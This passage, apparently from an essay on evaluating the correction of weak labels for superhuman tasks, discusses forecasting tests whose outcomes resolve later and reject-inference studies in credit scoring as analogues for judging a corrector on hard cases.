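A forecast can be checked once the outcome is known. Suppose a hurried forecaster gives weak probabilities for thousands of questions, and a correction method may use the outcomes of those that resolve within a week. The hidden cases are the questions that resolve after six months, so the difficulty cut-off is based on time until resolution. The researchers record the corrected probabilities before any of those questions resolve.

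This design prevents most of the leaks found in other tests. The outcomes do not exist yet, so nobody can tune a setting on them and no model can have memorised them. The design also reproduces an important feature of superhuman tasks, because no person can tell which of two sensible forecasts is better when they are made. Researchers should still leave out questions whose answers somebody already knows, such as the result of a vote already held in private.

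The drawback is that a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, and method A always assigns them 70% while method B assigns 60%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.22. The difference varies so much from question to question that a test needs about 320 independent questions before the expected gap of 0.01 equals its 95% margin of error. Real questions are often linked, since one election or market crash can settle dozens of them, so a test would usually need more.

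Forecasting also covers only part of what people will want from superhuman systems. Accuracy on six-month forecasts is a doubtful guide to accuracy on 30-year forecasts, and the outcomes of the longer forecasts are known too late to help with decisions that depend on them. Some forecasts can't be checked because people act on them. If a company rejects a change because the system predicts an outage, it never finds out whether the forecast was right.

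### Loans that a lender would normally refuse

Lenders have faced this problem for decades. A bank learns whether the applicants it accepts repay their loans, but not whether the ones it rejected would have. It uses data on the accepted applicants to build a model that scores everyone, including people unlike any it has lent to. Estimating the missing outcomes is called reject inference, and a bank normally can't check the estimates.

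Banasik, Crook and Thomas (2003), in *Sample Selection Bias in Credit Scoring Models*, found an exception. They used data from a lender that had accepted almost everyone, so they could treat the riskier applicants as rejected and still see how those applicants actually behaved. A model built only on applicants the lender's usual rule would have accepted was almost as accurate on all applicants as a model built on everyone. Correcting statistically for the missing group sometimes helped slightly.

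When the models were built on narrower groups, however, the safer the applicants used for training, the worse the predictions for applicants in general. Testing such a model on the same safe group, as a bank would have to do, also overstated its accuracy, sometimes by a lot. The company would make the same mistake if it judged a corrector by its score on short changes.

Crook and Banasik (2004) later studied applicants of this kind in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* They found that filling in the missing outcomes could bring a bank only modest gains, even when the simulated rejection rate was very high, and that the common methods they tried gave little or no benefit. These studies mainly compared how well the resulting models predicted repayment, so they are indirect evidence on whether each inferred outcome matched the real one.

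This closely resembles label correction in one respect, because the outcomes were missing for applicants judged risky, just as the company's verdicts are missing for difficult cases. Real outcomes later showed how much the missing data mattered. But the usual rule left a wide range of applicants in the training data, and risky applicants differ from safe ones mostly in degree, with lower incomes or more missed payments. The company's long changes, by contrast, can contain flaws that short ones never have. A bank also has no weak labels that might be systematically wrong about the people it rejected.

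A bank can, however, get the missing outcomes by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses. The company could similarly run a random sample of its hardest changes in an isolated copy of its system and record which ones fail. That would reveal flaws that cause failures quickly, but not those that only real customers, rare conditions or an attacker would trigger.
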